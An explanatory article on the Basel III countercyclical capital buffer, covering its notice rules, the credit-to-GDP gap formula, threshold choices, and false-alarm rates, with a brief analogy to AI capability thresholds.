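# The countercyclical capital buffer as a precedent for AI policy triggers

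## What is the countercyclical capital buffer, and why is it raised with notice?

The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is an international rule about how banks fund themselves. When credit in a country grows fast enough to worry the authorities, they require banks to have more capital. When trouble arrives, they drop the requirement so that banks can take losses and keep lending. Authorities announce increases up to a year ahead, but cuts apply immediately. The rule is part of Basel III, the standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Committee published the rule in December 2010 and phased it in from 2016, with full effect from January 2019, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*.

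### Capital, and how capital rules can make a downturn worse

A bank funds most of its loans with borrowed money, such as deposits, which it must repay in full. The rest is capital, which is money from shareholders plus profits the bank has kept. When a borrower defaults, capital takes the loss. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn that it is misleading to say banks "hold" capital, because capital is a source of funding, not cash in a vault. A bank with more capital can make the same loans while owing less to others.

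Regulators measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts in proportion to its riskiness, so a £100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as £50. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's common equity (roughly, ordinary shares and retained profits) must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. A permanent "capital conservation buffer" adds 2.5 percentage points for every bank. The countercyclical buffer is added to both, so when it is 2.5%, a bank needs common equity of 9.5%, before any surcharge for being large.

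Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £9.5 billion of common equity, just enough to meet its 9.5% requirement with the buffer in place. If it loses £2 billion in a recession, its ratio drops to about 7.5%. It can restore the ratio by raising capital or by holding fewer or safer assets, but few investors want to buy bank shares in a recession. To get back to 9.5% by shrinking alone, it would have to shed about £21 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the authority instead cuts the buffer to zero, the requirement falls to 7%, and the bank can meet it without reducing its lending.

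When many banks shrink together, the damage feeds on itself. Losses reduce banks' capital and outside funding becomes more expensive, so banks cut credit or sell assets, which weakens the economy and worsens the banks' own position again. *Addressing financial system procyclicality* (2008) describes this loop. The note, for a working group of the Financial Stability Forum (FSF, a group of financial authorities), is dated two weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. Regulators call anything that amplifies the cycle in this way "procyclical", and the buffer is called "countercyclical" because it is meant to counteract such effects.

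### What the buffer is for

The minimum requirements and the conservation buffer exist to keep individual banks solvent. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives the countercyclical buffer a wider aim, which is to ensure that banks as a group have enough capital to keep credit flowing through a period of stress without raising doubts about their solvency. It describes restraining the boom beforehand as only a "positive side benefit". Capital costs more than other funding, so a higher requirement makes loans slightly more expensive and reduces demand for them. A footnote in the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer proposal* (2010), the draft of that guidance from five months earlier, says the link between required buffers and the price of credit was "not yet well understood".

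Given this ranking of aims, the buffer fails if banks lack the capital when losses come, but not just because a boom continues after an authority raises it.

### The rules

Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, each member country names an authority that sets the buffer rate between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In Britain this is the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. A country may set a rate above 2.5% for its own banks. The authority starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of private-sector credit to GDP and its long-term trend. A Basel formula converts this gap into a rate called the buffer guide, which the authority must consider but need not follow. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) calls this arrangement "guided discretion", meaning that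 a public formula gives the starting point and an authority decides the rate and explains its decision. EU and British authorities review the rate every quarter. The Basel Committee also recommends quarterly reviews, but asks for only one public statement a year if nothing changes.

A bank that falls short of the buffer can keep lending, but it faces limits on how much of its profits it can pay out as dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The limits tighten in four steps. In the British version, described in the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023), a bank that meets at least three quarters of its combined buffers can distribute 60% of its profits, and the share falls to 40%, 20% and then zero as the shortfall grows. The bank in the example above, which has 7.5% where the rules ask for 9.5%, has three of its five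 points of buffer left and could pay out 40%.

In principle, then, that bank could keep all its loans by using its buffers and paying its shareholders less for a while, but banks seem reluctant to do this. *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), the Basel Committee's evaluation of the new rules, cites several studies of the Covid-19 period which found that lending grew more slowly at banks close to their buffer thresholds than at banks with more capital above them. Some of this is healthy, since a weak bank ought to be careful, and the Committee warns that government support during the pandemic makes the effects hard to separate. Still, the pattern is why it matters that an authority can lower the threshold itself, instead of only telling banks that they may cross it.

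A bank's buffer rate depends on where its borrowers are, not on where the bank is based. In the Bank of England's illustration, a bank that does half its lending in Britain, where the rate is 2%, and half in a country where the rate is 1% faces a rate of 1.5% on all its risk-weighted assets. This requires each country's supervisors to impose other countries' rates on their own banks, which regulators call reciprocity. It is mandatory among Basel Committee members for rates up to 2.5%. A home supervisor may demand more than the foreign rate but never less. Without reciprocity, a country that raised its buffer would put its own banks at a disadvantage, and foreign banks would take over the lending. An authority that foresaw this might never raise the buffer.

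### Twelve months, or up to twelve

The notice period is the time between the announcement of a requirement and the date it becomes binding. The Basel Committee fixed it at 12 months in its July 2010 draft, then changed this to "up to 12 months" in the final text, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The Committee confirms in its FAQ that supervisors may bring the date forward if they think it necessary.

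Legislators and regulators wrote this into law, which made a short notice period harder to justify. The EU's version is Article 136 of Directive 2013/36/EU. The US version is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, under *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*.

| Rules | Notice for an increase | Shorter notice | Start of a cut |
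|---|---|---|---|
| Basel standard | Up to 12 months | If the supervisor thinks it necessary | At once |
| EU directive | At most 12 months | Only in exceptional circumstances, which the authority must publish | No waiting period in the directive |
| Britain | In general 12 months, never longer | Only in exceptional circumstances | At once |
| United States | 12 months | If the Federal Reserve Board states its reasons | The day after the announcement, or as soon as the law allows |

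The Basel text lets supervisors choose a notice period of, say, three or nine months, while EU and American law require them to justify shortening it. Under reciprocity, if a country shortens its notice period, foreign supervisors should try to match the date, but they may take up to 12 months. Until they match it, some lenders in that country will still be subject to the old rate.

The American procedure is slower than it appears in the table. In the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016), a policy statement on how it would use the buffer, the Board said that it expects to ask for public comment before any increase, generally for at least 30 days. The 12 months' notice starts only when the Board announces its final decision, although it raised the possibility of counting from the proposal instead. It also wrote that conditions might warrant an "earlier or later" effective date,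 but the regulation provides only for an earlier one. An increased rate automatically returns to zero after 12 months unless the Board acts to keep or change it.

### Slow up, fast down

Banks need notice because capital takes time to build. A bank can keep profits instead of paying them out, or it can sell new shares. The Bank of England judges that keeping profits does less harm to the economy, particularly under stressed conditions, but it can be slow. If a bank earns 1% of its risk-weighted assets a year, normally pays half of that to shareholders, and its assets stay level, its capital ratio rises by half a percentage point in a year, or by one point if it pays no dividend. Raising the buffer rate from zero to 2.5% would require far more capital than this bank could build from a year's profits. This is one reason the Bank of England now aims for a rate of around 2% even in ordinary times.

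A bank can meet a higher ratio more quickly by lending less, which regulators would rather not provoke. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, in *Banks and capital requirements*, describe this as the typical way banks cut their risk-weighted assets. They also found that banks use credit default swaps to do so, buying noticeably more of this insurance against default on their loans to firms in a country when it raises its buffer. In the middle of a boom, a little less lending may do no harm, and the side benefit depends on it. But if the boom is already ending, an abrupt increase in the buffer would cause the credit squeeze it is meant to prevent.

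The 2010 footnote explaining the 12-month notice period gives two further reasons for it. The first is to avoid the risk that banks would treat the buffer as a new minimum, presumably because a bank that fears a sudden increase will keep the full amount at all times. The second is that banks were expected to start reacting during the notice period, as soon as an authority announces an increase, rather than waiting until it takes effect.

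These considerations all favour cutting the rate without notice, because a cut is meant to stop banks from reducing their lending this quarter. With a year's notice, the bank in the example would spend the year shedding loans to meet a requirement that was about to end. The 2008 note to the FSF states the general principle that buffers banks may not run down become minimums, and "from shock absorbers turn into shock amplifiers". According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), this is the only buffer labelled "releasable" in the Basel framework. A release is a cut in the rate that takes effect at once so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

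Releasing the buffer quickly is not enough, because a bank that expects the requirement back in six months will hold on to the capital. Authorities should therefore indicate how long they expect the release to last. EU law requires this, but the authority is not bound by the period it states. Banks may use the freed capital as they like, including paying it out, unless their supervisor thinks a payout imprudent and forbids it. If risks fade without a crisis, the authority can lower the rate gradually. How well releases work is uncertain. The Basel Committee's evaluation found that lower capital requirements in general helped banks to keep lending during the pandemic, but the evidence for this buffer was weaker, perhaps because few countries had one to release.

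### Timing, and the link to AI

Giving notice requires an authority to see trouble coming. A trigger is a stated condition that, when met, starts a stated policy response. For the buffer, the condition is a wide enough credit-to-GDP gap, although the response also depends on an authority's judgement. Lead time is the time between an indicator crossing its trigger and the harm arriving. A requirement takes effect in time only if the lead time is longer than the notice period plus the months an authority spends collecting data and deciding. The Bank of England chose its core indicators because they can warn of trouble, usually one to three years ahead. If the warning comes only one year ahead, a 12-month notice period leaves no time to collect data and decide.

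A trigger can raise a false alarm, by firing when no crisis follows within the stated period, or miss a crisis, by not firing before it. A longer notice period pushes an authority to act on weaker signs and so risk more false alarms. In the American consultation, one commenter wanted the buffer to rise only once credit growth was excessive. The Federal Reserve refused, partly because of the 12-month phase-in, and decided to act when vulnerabilities are "meaningfully above normal".

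People who write safety rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The safeguards might be tighter security against theft of the model or better monitoring for misuse, and like bank capital they take time to build. If the requirement takes effect only when the model already has the dangerous ability, the developer must either stop or continue without protection. An earlier trigger avoids this choice, but someone then has to decide how much earlier it should be, and how many false alarms companies and governments will tolerate before they ignore the warnings. Bank regulators have had to answer both questions, with a published formula and a fixed maximum notice period, and their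 decisions are on record.

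## How is the indicator calculated, and how early must it fire?

A supervisor can calculate the buffer guide in a spreadsheet from two series, private-sector credit and GDP. It is harder to decide how quickly the slope of the long-term trend in the credit-to-GDP ratio may change, and how far the ratio must exceed that trend before the guide rises above zero. The Basel Committee set this threshold with the 12-month notice period in mind.

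### The ratio

Credit here means all the debt of households and non-financial firms, whoever the lender is, so it covers bonds and foreign loans as well as loans from local banks. The buffer applies only to banks, but banks can suffer when other lenders drive a lending boom. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014), the analysis behind the European guidance, gives the example of a company that defaults on a foreign lender and will probably default on its local bank too. A narrower definition would also tempt banks to move loans to lenders it doesn't cover. The Basel Committee left out government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, so including it would blur the signal.

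The authority divides the stock of credit by the GDP of the latest four quarters. In the Committee's worked example, British credit in the third quarter of 2006 was about £1,838 billion and annual GDP was about £1,306 billion, so the ratio was 140.7%. The credit figure covers only sterling lending by banks and building societies, because the guidance lets countries start with the broadest data they have.

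### The trend

A ratio of 140.7% means little by itself. Credit can outgrow GDP for decades as a financial system develops, and countries differ enormously, so the formula compares each country with its own past. It does this with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool that economists use to separate a slow movement from the fluctuations around it. Given the ratios $r_1,\dots,r_t$ up to the current quarter, the filter picks the trend values $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_t$ that minimise

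$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}(r_s-\tau_s)^2+\lambda\sum_{s=2}^{t-1}\big[(\tau_{s+1}-\tau_s)-(\tau_s-\tau_{s-1})\big]^2$$

The first sum grows as the trend moves further from the actual ratio, and the second grows as the trend's slope changes more from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight of the second sum relative to the first. If λ is zero, the trend equals the data and the gap is always zero, while an extremely large λ makes the trend effectively a straight line. A line that climbs steadily adds nothing to the second sum, so the formula allows for long-run growth in credit.

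The Committee set λ at 400,000, which heavily penalizes bends in the trend. Changing the slope by a tenth of a percentage point between one quarter and the next adds 4,000 to the total, as much as missing the actual ratio by ten points in each of 40 quarters. With λ at 1,600, the usual value for quarterly business-cycle data, the same bend adds only 16, as much as a four-point miss in a single quarter.

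The figure of 400,000 depends on an assumption about how long credit cycles last. Under a common scaling rule, λ rises with the fourth power of the length of the cycle. If credit cycles are four times as long as business cycles, λ should be 1,600 × 4⁴, or 409,600, which the Committee's economists rounded. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) finds this assumption reasonable because crises in its data occur every 20 to 25 years on average. However, the fourth power makes λ very sensitive to the assumed cycle length. In *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, the Danish Systemic Risk Council puts the business cycle at about eight years and the financial cycle at 15 to 20. Even a 20-year financial cycle is only two and a half times as long as that business cycle, which gives a λ of 62,500. The better argument for 400,000 is that trends calculated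 with it did well in tests against past crises.

The filter is "one-sided", meaning that each quarter the authority runs it only on data up to that quarter and keeps the last point of the resulting curve. The published trend is made up of these last points, each from a different curve. A curve fitted to the whole history would describe the past better, but nobody could have used it in 2006 because it depends on credit data from 2008.

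The drawback of this realism is that recent data pull the trend's end-point up or down. Between the end of 2003 and 2007q3, the British ratio rose by 30 points, from 120.2% to 150.3%. The trend rose by 16 points, more than half as much, leaving a gap of 14 points. Part of the trend's rise was ordinary growth in credit, and part was the boom raising the benchmark against which the authority measures it. Later revisions can also move the end-point. No filter can separate a credit boom from lasting financial development. For example, Detken and colleagues found that the standard method would have given Ireland a positive gap for more than 20 consecutive years.

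### From the gap to a rate

The conversion is a straight line between two thresholds. With the gap in percentage points and the rate in percent of risk-weighted assets,

$$\text{guide}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if gap}\le 2\\[2pt] 2.5\times\dfrac{\text{gap}-2}{8} & \text{if } 2<\text{gap}<10\\[2pt] 2.5 & \text{if gap}\ge 10\end{cases}$$

Between the thresholds, each extra point of gap raises the guide by about 0.31 percentage points, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. In Denmark the actual rate moves in steps of 0.25 points.

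The same thresholds apply everywhere. The Basel Committee looked for a link between the size of the gap and a country's stage of development, measured for instance by income per head, and found none. But the thresholds are in points of GDP, so they are looser for countries with little debt. If the trend is 50% of GDP, credit must exceed it by 4% of the trend before the guide rises above zero, compared with only 1% if the trend is 200% of GDP.

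The conversion does not estimate how much banks might lose. The European Systemic Risk Board calls it an "ad hoc methodology" but still recommends that every EU authority calculate and publish the result each quarter. Drehmann and colleagues say that a good instrument should, among other things, provide a buffer large enough to absorb the losses that follow, but their statistical work deals with timing. The evidence for the formula is therefore mostly about when to raise the buffer, and it gives much less support for any particular rate.

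### Why the Committee preferred credit to prices, profits and spreads

The buffer needs an indicator that rises early and gradually while the economy still looks healthy, and stays high until the losses come. Most of the obvious candidates lack one of these properties.

Property and share prices usually boom before a banking crisis, but they also tend to fall well before it begins. An authority that followed them mechanically would release the buffer before banks had lost anything. Bank profits rose before the 2007 crises in Britain and the United States and before the Spanish crisis of the early 1990s, but they were a poor guide elsewhere. American banks' total pre-tax profits even increased during the strains of the early 1990s, as their loan write-offs grew. Loan losses are also a poor signal. They are low in every expansion, mild or strong, so a rule that used them would call for very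 high buffers near the start of each one.

Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay over safe ones, did well around 2007, narrowing before the crisis and jumping when it started. However, the Basel Committee had data on more than one cycle only for the United States, where spreads would have justified a bigger and longer buffer build-up before the 2001 recession than before 2007. Spreads also vary too little in good times. When Drehmann and colleagues tested the cost of insuring banks' debt against default, a threshold of 20 basis points (0.2%) flagged all four crises in the sample and a threshold of 5 basis points flagged none. An authority cannot use an indicator that moves within such a narrow range to decide whether to set the buffer at 0.5% or 2.5%.

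GDP growth works poorly as an indicator because business cycles are shorter than credit cycles. In more than half of the recessions that Drehmann and colleagues examined, credit was still growing faster than inflation. Credit growth came closer to matching the gap's performance, but the Committee preferred the gap because it is a ratio of levels and does not swing from quarter to quarter. Across 36 countries and 49 crises, Drehmann and colleagues found that the gap typically widens three or four years before a crisis. They also found that, at thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises, it gives fewer false alarms than the other indicators.

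Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected to using the credit-to-GDP gap because it tends to move against GDP growth, so a rule based on it might raise capital requirements in a slump. They proposed using credit growth instead. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that the buffer is meant to follow the financial cycle, and that the gap does move with that cycle. This is a fair answer if the aim is only to protect banks, but not if it is to smooth the economy.

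An indicator can also be very accurate but fire too late to be useful. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, compared early warning indicators quarter by quarter for 25 crises in 27 economies. The debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, was the most accurate shortly before a crisis. It was nearly perfect in the last four quarters but got steadily worse further ahead. The credit-to-GDP gap performed consistently well as far as five years ahead. If banks have a year to comply, a near-perfect warning nine months before a crisis is too late, and a somewhat less accurate one three years before is more useful.

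### How the notice period set the thresholds

The Basel Committee set criteria for the thresholds before choosing them. The lower threshold had to be high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times, but low enough for them to build capital gradually before a crisis. Since banks have a year to raise capital, the Committee concluded that the gap should cross this threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, such as those in the United States in 2007 and Japan in the 1990s.

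Reducing the lower threshold gives earlier warning of crises but also more warnings in quiet years. The Committee chose thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at the gap before 24 past crises, and a more formal test supported the choice as a compromise between missed crises and false alarms. The table gives the average gap before the nine crises that the Committee classed as very severe. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the average gap in the second year before the crisis.

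| Crisis | Third year before | Second year before | Last year before | Guide at the second-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway 1990 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 13.2 | 2.5% |
| Finland 1991 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 2.5% |
| Sweden 1991 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 2.5% |
| Japan 1992 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| Mexico 1994 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 2.5% |
| Britain 2007 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 1.4% |
| United States 2007 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 2.3% |
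| Ireland 2008 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 2.5% |
| Netherlands 2008 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 19.5 | 2.5% |

In all nine cases the average gap was above 2 in the third year before the crisis, so it crossed the lower threshold as early as the Committee wanted. The upper threshold seems less reliable. The Committee asked that the buffer be at its maximum before a major crisis, but a guide of 2.5% in the last year before the crisis becomes binding only after the notice period. If an authority needs more than a year to turn a reading into a binding rate, it has to rely on readings from the second year before the crisis, and in Britain, Japan and the United States those would have given less than the full rate.

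Japan's gap also fell too early. Three to five years before the crisis it was above 10, but it averaged 2.5 in the last year, with a low of 0.6. An authority that followed the guide both up and down would have imposed the full buffer and then removed nearly all of it before the crisis began. To have the capital in place, it would have needed to ignore the formula and keep the rate high.

### The British case, quarter by quarter

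Britain had the shortest warning of the nine, so it best shows the effect of delays. The Basel Committee dates the crisis to 2007q3, when depositors queued outside the mortgage lender Northern Rock. The ratios, trends and gaps below are the Committee's, and the guide is calculated from them using the formula.

| Quarter | Quarters before the crisis | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
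| 2004q2 | 13 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004q3 | 12 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005q2 | 9 | 127.9 | 125.2 | 2.7 | 0.22% |
| 2005q3 | 8 | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2005q4 | 7 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.91% |
| 2006q1 | 6 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006q2 | 5 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41% |
| 2006q3 | 4 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.50% |
| 2006q4 | 3 | 140.9 | 131.9 | 9.0 | 2.19% |
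| 2007q1 | 2 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.50% |
| 2007q3 | 0 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.50% |

Suppose an authority had followed the guide, given 12 months' notice of every increase, and somehow known each quarter's gap within the quarter. The gap passed 2 in 2004q3, three years before the crisis, and reached 10 in 2006q3. The full buffer of 2.5%, if announced then, would have taken effect in 2007q3, just as the crisis began.

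Even this assumes that the authority ignored the next reading. In 2006q4 the gap dipped to 9.0 percentage points and the buffer guide to about 2.2%. Cuts take effect immediately, so an authority that followed the formula exactly would have lowered the coming requirement. When the gap widened again in early 2007, the new increase would not have become binding until 2008.

More realistically, the authority's data would be two quarters old. When it met in 2006q3, its latest gap would have been 6.2, for 2006q1, which gives a guide of 1.31%. With 12 months' notice, that is the highest rate that could have been binding in 2007q3. The authority would have seen the gap of 10 only in 2007q1, and a rate of 2.5% announced then would have started in 2008q1. The two-quarter delay would have cut the buffer in 2007q3 by nearly half, because the gap widened by almost four points between 2006q1 and 2006q3.

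The first of the three years of warning was weak, because the gap hovered around 3 and the guide never rose above about 0.3%. The lead time was 12 quarters for the first quarter-point, six for half of the maximum rate, and four for the full rate. Moving the lower threshold would mainly have changed the date of the first signal. With a lower threshold of 4, the first signal would have come a year later and half of the maximum rate one quarter later. With a lower threshold of zero, the first signal would have come only half a year earlier. In both cases, the guide would still have reached its maximum in 2006q3 as long as the upper threshold stayed at 10.

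The example also makes the formula look better than the evidence justifies. It uses the data as they stood in 2010, whereas officials in 2006 would have worked from earlier estimates. The Committee also chose the thresholds partly by looking at this crisis, so the British boom is not an independent test of them. Detken and colleagues give the same caveat about their own thresholds, which they fitted and evaluated on the same crises.

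### Why the gap cannot time a release

The British gap kept growing after the crisis began, from 14.0 in 2007q3 to 17.7 a year later, when Lehman Brothers failed, and 23.8 in 2009q1. The guide stayed at 2.5% throughout, so an authority that waited for it to fall would have kept the full requirement in place during the worst of the credit squeeze.

Drehmann and colleagues found that the gap normally stays high for one to two years after a crisis starts. Companies draw on credit lines that banks have already promised them, and banks hesitate to call in existing loans even as they refuse new ones, so total credit can keep rising. GDP then falls, which raises the credit-to-GDP ratio further. In 2009q2 British credit shrank, but the gap was still 21 percentage points.

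Releasing the buffer requires a signal that trouble has already arrived, and market prices can provide one quickly. Detken and colleagues had the best results with the spread between two short-term interest rates that shows how far banks trust one another, the spread on bonds that banks back with pools of loans, and the European Central Bank's index of financial stress. Most of these series are short, though, so the results mainly reflect 2008. Spreads can also jump when no banking crisis follows, as they did after the dot-com boom. The European Systemic Risk Board therefore asks authorities to use even more judgement when releasing the buffer than when building it up. A cut needs no advance notice, so authorities can at least act on current information.

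### Adding up the lead time

An increase in the buffer protects banks only if

$$\text{lead time}\ \ge\ \text{data lag}+\text{decision time}+\text{notice period}+\text{extra build-up time}$$

The data lag is the time between the end of a quarter and the publication of its figures. The Danish Systemic Risk Council also watches a narrower measure of bank lending, which is available monthly, because the accounts needed for the broad credit measure are published relatively late. The narrower measure shortens the lag but may miss credit from other lenders.

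Decision time includes hesitation as well as the wait for the next quarterly meeting. Drehmann and Juselius point out that policymakers generally watch a development for some time before responding, and that they need a signal that does not keep switching on and off. In the British case, an official who wanted to see a clear upward movement after the first crossing in 2004q3 would have waited until 2005q3.

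Drehmann and Juselius add the data lag and this hesitation to the year's notice. They conclude that a useful signal must come at least one and a half to two years before the crisis. In Britain, a total delay of six quarters would have left a rate of 1.31% in force at the start of the crisis, and a delay of eight quarters would have left only 0.75%.

Banks may also need longer than the notice period to build the capital. The Danish council starts early and raises the rate gradually so that banks can meet each increase from profits instead of selling shares. This is harder in a boom. British credit grew by 13% in the year to 2006q3. A bank growing at that pace, with common equity of 7% of its risk-weighted assets, needs new capital worth about 0.9% of those assets each year to keep its ratio level. If it earns 1% of those assets a year, it has almost nothing left for a higher buffer, even if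 it pays no dividend. It can then sell shares, which is easiest in a boom, or slow its lending.

Even if its assets did not grow, the bank would need ten quarters of retained profits to build a 2.5-point buffer, six more than the notice period provides. A data lag of two quarters and one quarter to decide bring the total to 13 quarters. The first British signal, to raise the buffer by a quarter of a point, came 12 quarters before the crisis.

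A warning can also come too early. Drehmann and Juselius put the useful limit at about five years before a crisis, because booms are popular and a policy that restrains one for years without visible cause loses support. Detken and colleagues also count a signal as correct only if it comes one to five years before a crisis.

An authority that cannot shorten its delays can instead make the formula react more strongly to small gaps. Britain would have needed an upper threshold of 4.9 instead of 10 to have the full 2.5% buffer in place in 2007q3, given a delay of seven quarters between the gap being measured and the rate taking effect (two for data, one to decide and four of notice). With that threshold, banks would also have faced the full requirement in every other country and period where the gap reached 4.9, including those in which no crisis followed.

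## How often has the indicator been wrong?

The credit-to-GDP gap rose early before most banking crises that grew out of domestic lending. It was also high for years in countries that had no crisis, and it gave no useful warning in several countries whose banks lost money abroad. *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021) found that the gap gives the wrong signal in about 30% of quarters. Because crises are rare, an error rate that high means most of its alarms are false.

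### The Basel Committee's own test

The Basel Committee published its test on past data together with the 2010 guidance. It sorted 24 crises into nine very severe ones, nine others with domestic causes, and six that reached a country through its banks' foreign exposures. The table shows how many crises in each group had an average gap above 2, the level at which the buffer guide rises above zero.

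| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 in third year before | In second year before | In last year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| From abroad | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 18 home-grown crises, only South Africa's in 1989 had no signal in the second year before it, when the gap averaged zero. But a gap above 2 can be a very weak warning. In the five years before Spain's 1993 crisis, the gap's yearly average never went above 3.5, so the guide would have stayed below 0.5%. France's gap averaged 3.8 in the second year before its 1994 crisis and then fell below zero, so an authority following the guide would have removed the buffer just before banks needed it.

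The indicator did much worse on crises that came from abroad. Germany's gap averaged −11 in the year before the crisis of 2007, and Japan's averaged −6 in the year before 2008. Switzerland's peaked at 3.1 in the last year before its crisis. That gives a buffer guide of about 0.3%, but banks get 12 months' notice, so the buffer would have taken effect too late. These readings were probably accurate. The gap measures what a country's residents owe, and German households and firms were not borrowing unusually much, but German banks lost money on foreign assets, which the gap does not cover.

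Reciprocity solves only a small part of this problem. If a tenth of a German bank's lending had gone to American borrowers, and the American buffer rate had been 2.5%, the bank's own buffer rate would have been 0.25%.

The Committee also published yearly average gaps for its member countries, which include some long false alarms. Germany's gap was above 6 in every year from 1997 to 2001 and reached 10.6 in 1999, so the guide would have been at or near its maximum for much of that time. The Committee points out that German banks were under severe strain around 2000, though there was no full crisis. Australia is a clearer false alarm. Its gap rose from 10.9 in 2004 to 17.0 in 2007, which gives the full 2.5% buffer in each of those years, and no crisis followed.

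Whether a signal counts as wrong can depend on which crisis dates are used. Spain's gap was above 10 from 1999 onwards and reached 42 in 2007, yet the Committee's 2010 tables record no Spanish crisis in those years. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021) records one in 2007–08. Spain is therefore the biggest false alarm in the data if the Committee's dates are used, but a correct warning if the 2021 paper's are, although the full buffer would have been due about nine years early.

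### Which countries would it have picked in 2007?

The Committee chose its thresholds partly by looking at the crises in its own table, so its results overstate the formula's accuracy. Beltran and colleagues examined only the 2007–08 crisis, testing which of 21 advanced economies the gap would have flagged just before it. Their baseline was the standard gap with a trigger of 9, a value from earlier research.

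| | Crisis in 2007–08 | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Gap never above 9 | 6 | 2 |

The gap was right about ten countries out of 21. It gave false alarms for five: Australia, New Zealand, Italy, Norway and Finland. Beltran and colleagues tried four other ways of separating credit from its trend, and all four flagged the same five countries when applied to all the data up to 2018. A better estimate of the trend would not have helped, because these countries really had borrowed heavily and still avoided a crisis.

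A lower trigger would have done better in this case. At 2, where the buffer guide starts, the gap would have caught 11 of the 14 crises and raised the same five false alarms. It would still have missed Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

The choice of credit data can matter as much as the trigger. In the Basel Committee's table, which used lending by Dutch banks, the Dutch gap averaged 19.5 in the year before the crisis. In Beltran and colleagues' data, which covered credit from all sources, it never rose above 3.2 in the three years before the crisis. The same formula gives the full buffer for the first series and less than 0.4% for the second, though later data revisions may explain part of the difference.

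The gap does even worse in emerging markets, where the trigger of 9 missed more than half of the crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defended the gap against this criticism in 2014, but Drehmann and Yetman later also found that it was less accurate in emerging markets, and that its accuracy there was much less certain. Beltran and colleagues suggest that other weaknesses matter more in these markets, such as government deficits or debts in foreign currency.

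### Measuring accuracy across all triggers

The number of hits and false alarms depends on where the trigger is set. If it is very low, the alarm is always on, so it catches every crisis but is wrong in every normal quarter. Raising the trigger reduces both hits and false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of pre-crisis quarters with an alarm against the share of normal quarters with one, for every possible trigger.

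The area under the curve measures how well an indicator separates pre-crisis quarters from normal ones. It is the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect indicator has an area of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an area of 0.5.

Drehmann and Yetman calculated this area for 41 economies with 27 crises, using data from 1970 to 2017 and testing the gap from 1985 onwards. They counted the 12 quarters before each crisis as pre-crisis and left out the crises themselves. The standard gap had an area of 0.77. Among triggers that caught at least 66% of pre-crisis quarters, a gap of 6 had the least noise. That trigger also gave false alarms in 29% of normal quarters.

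The figure of about 30% wrong signals is an average over quiet quarters and quarters before a crisis. An authority that followed the credit-to-GDP gap mechanically for ten years would be wrong for about three of them. Because most years are quiet, most of those three would be too.

Beltran and colleagues point out that the area under the curve gives weight to triggers no authority would choose, such as one set so high that it misses most crises. Two indicators with the same area can therefore perform quite differently at the triggers an authority might choose.

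### Why most alarms are false

An official who sees an alarm wants to know how likely a crisis is now. That probability depends partly on how common crises are, so the area and the hit rate aren't enough to determine it.

Take an illustrative case with 1,000 quarters, of which 10%, or 100, come shortly before a crisis. The indicator catches 80% of these and also fires in 20% of the others. That makes 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones:

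$$\frac{180}{80+180}\approx 69\%$$

In 1,000 quarters, of which 100 precede a crisis, an indicator that is right in 80% of both pre-crisis and other quarters gives 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so about 69% of its alarms are false. If it caught all 100 pre-crisis quarters, 180 of 280 alarms, or 64%, would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would leave 45 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so 36% would be false. Because crises are rare, the share of false alarms depends mostly on how often the indicator is wrong in quiet times.

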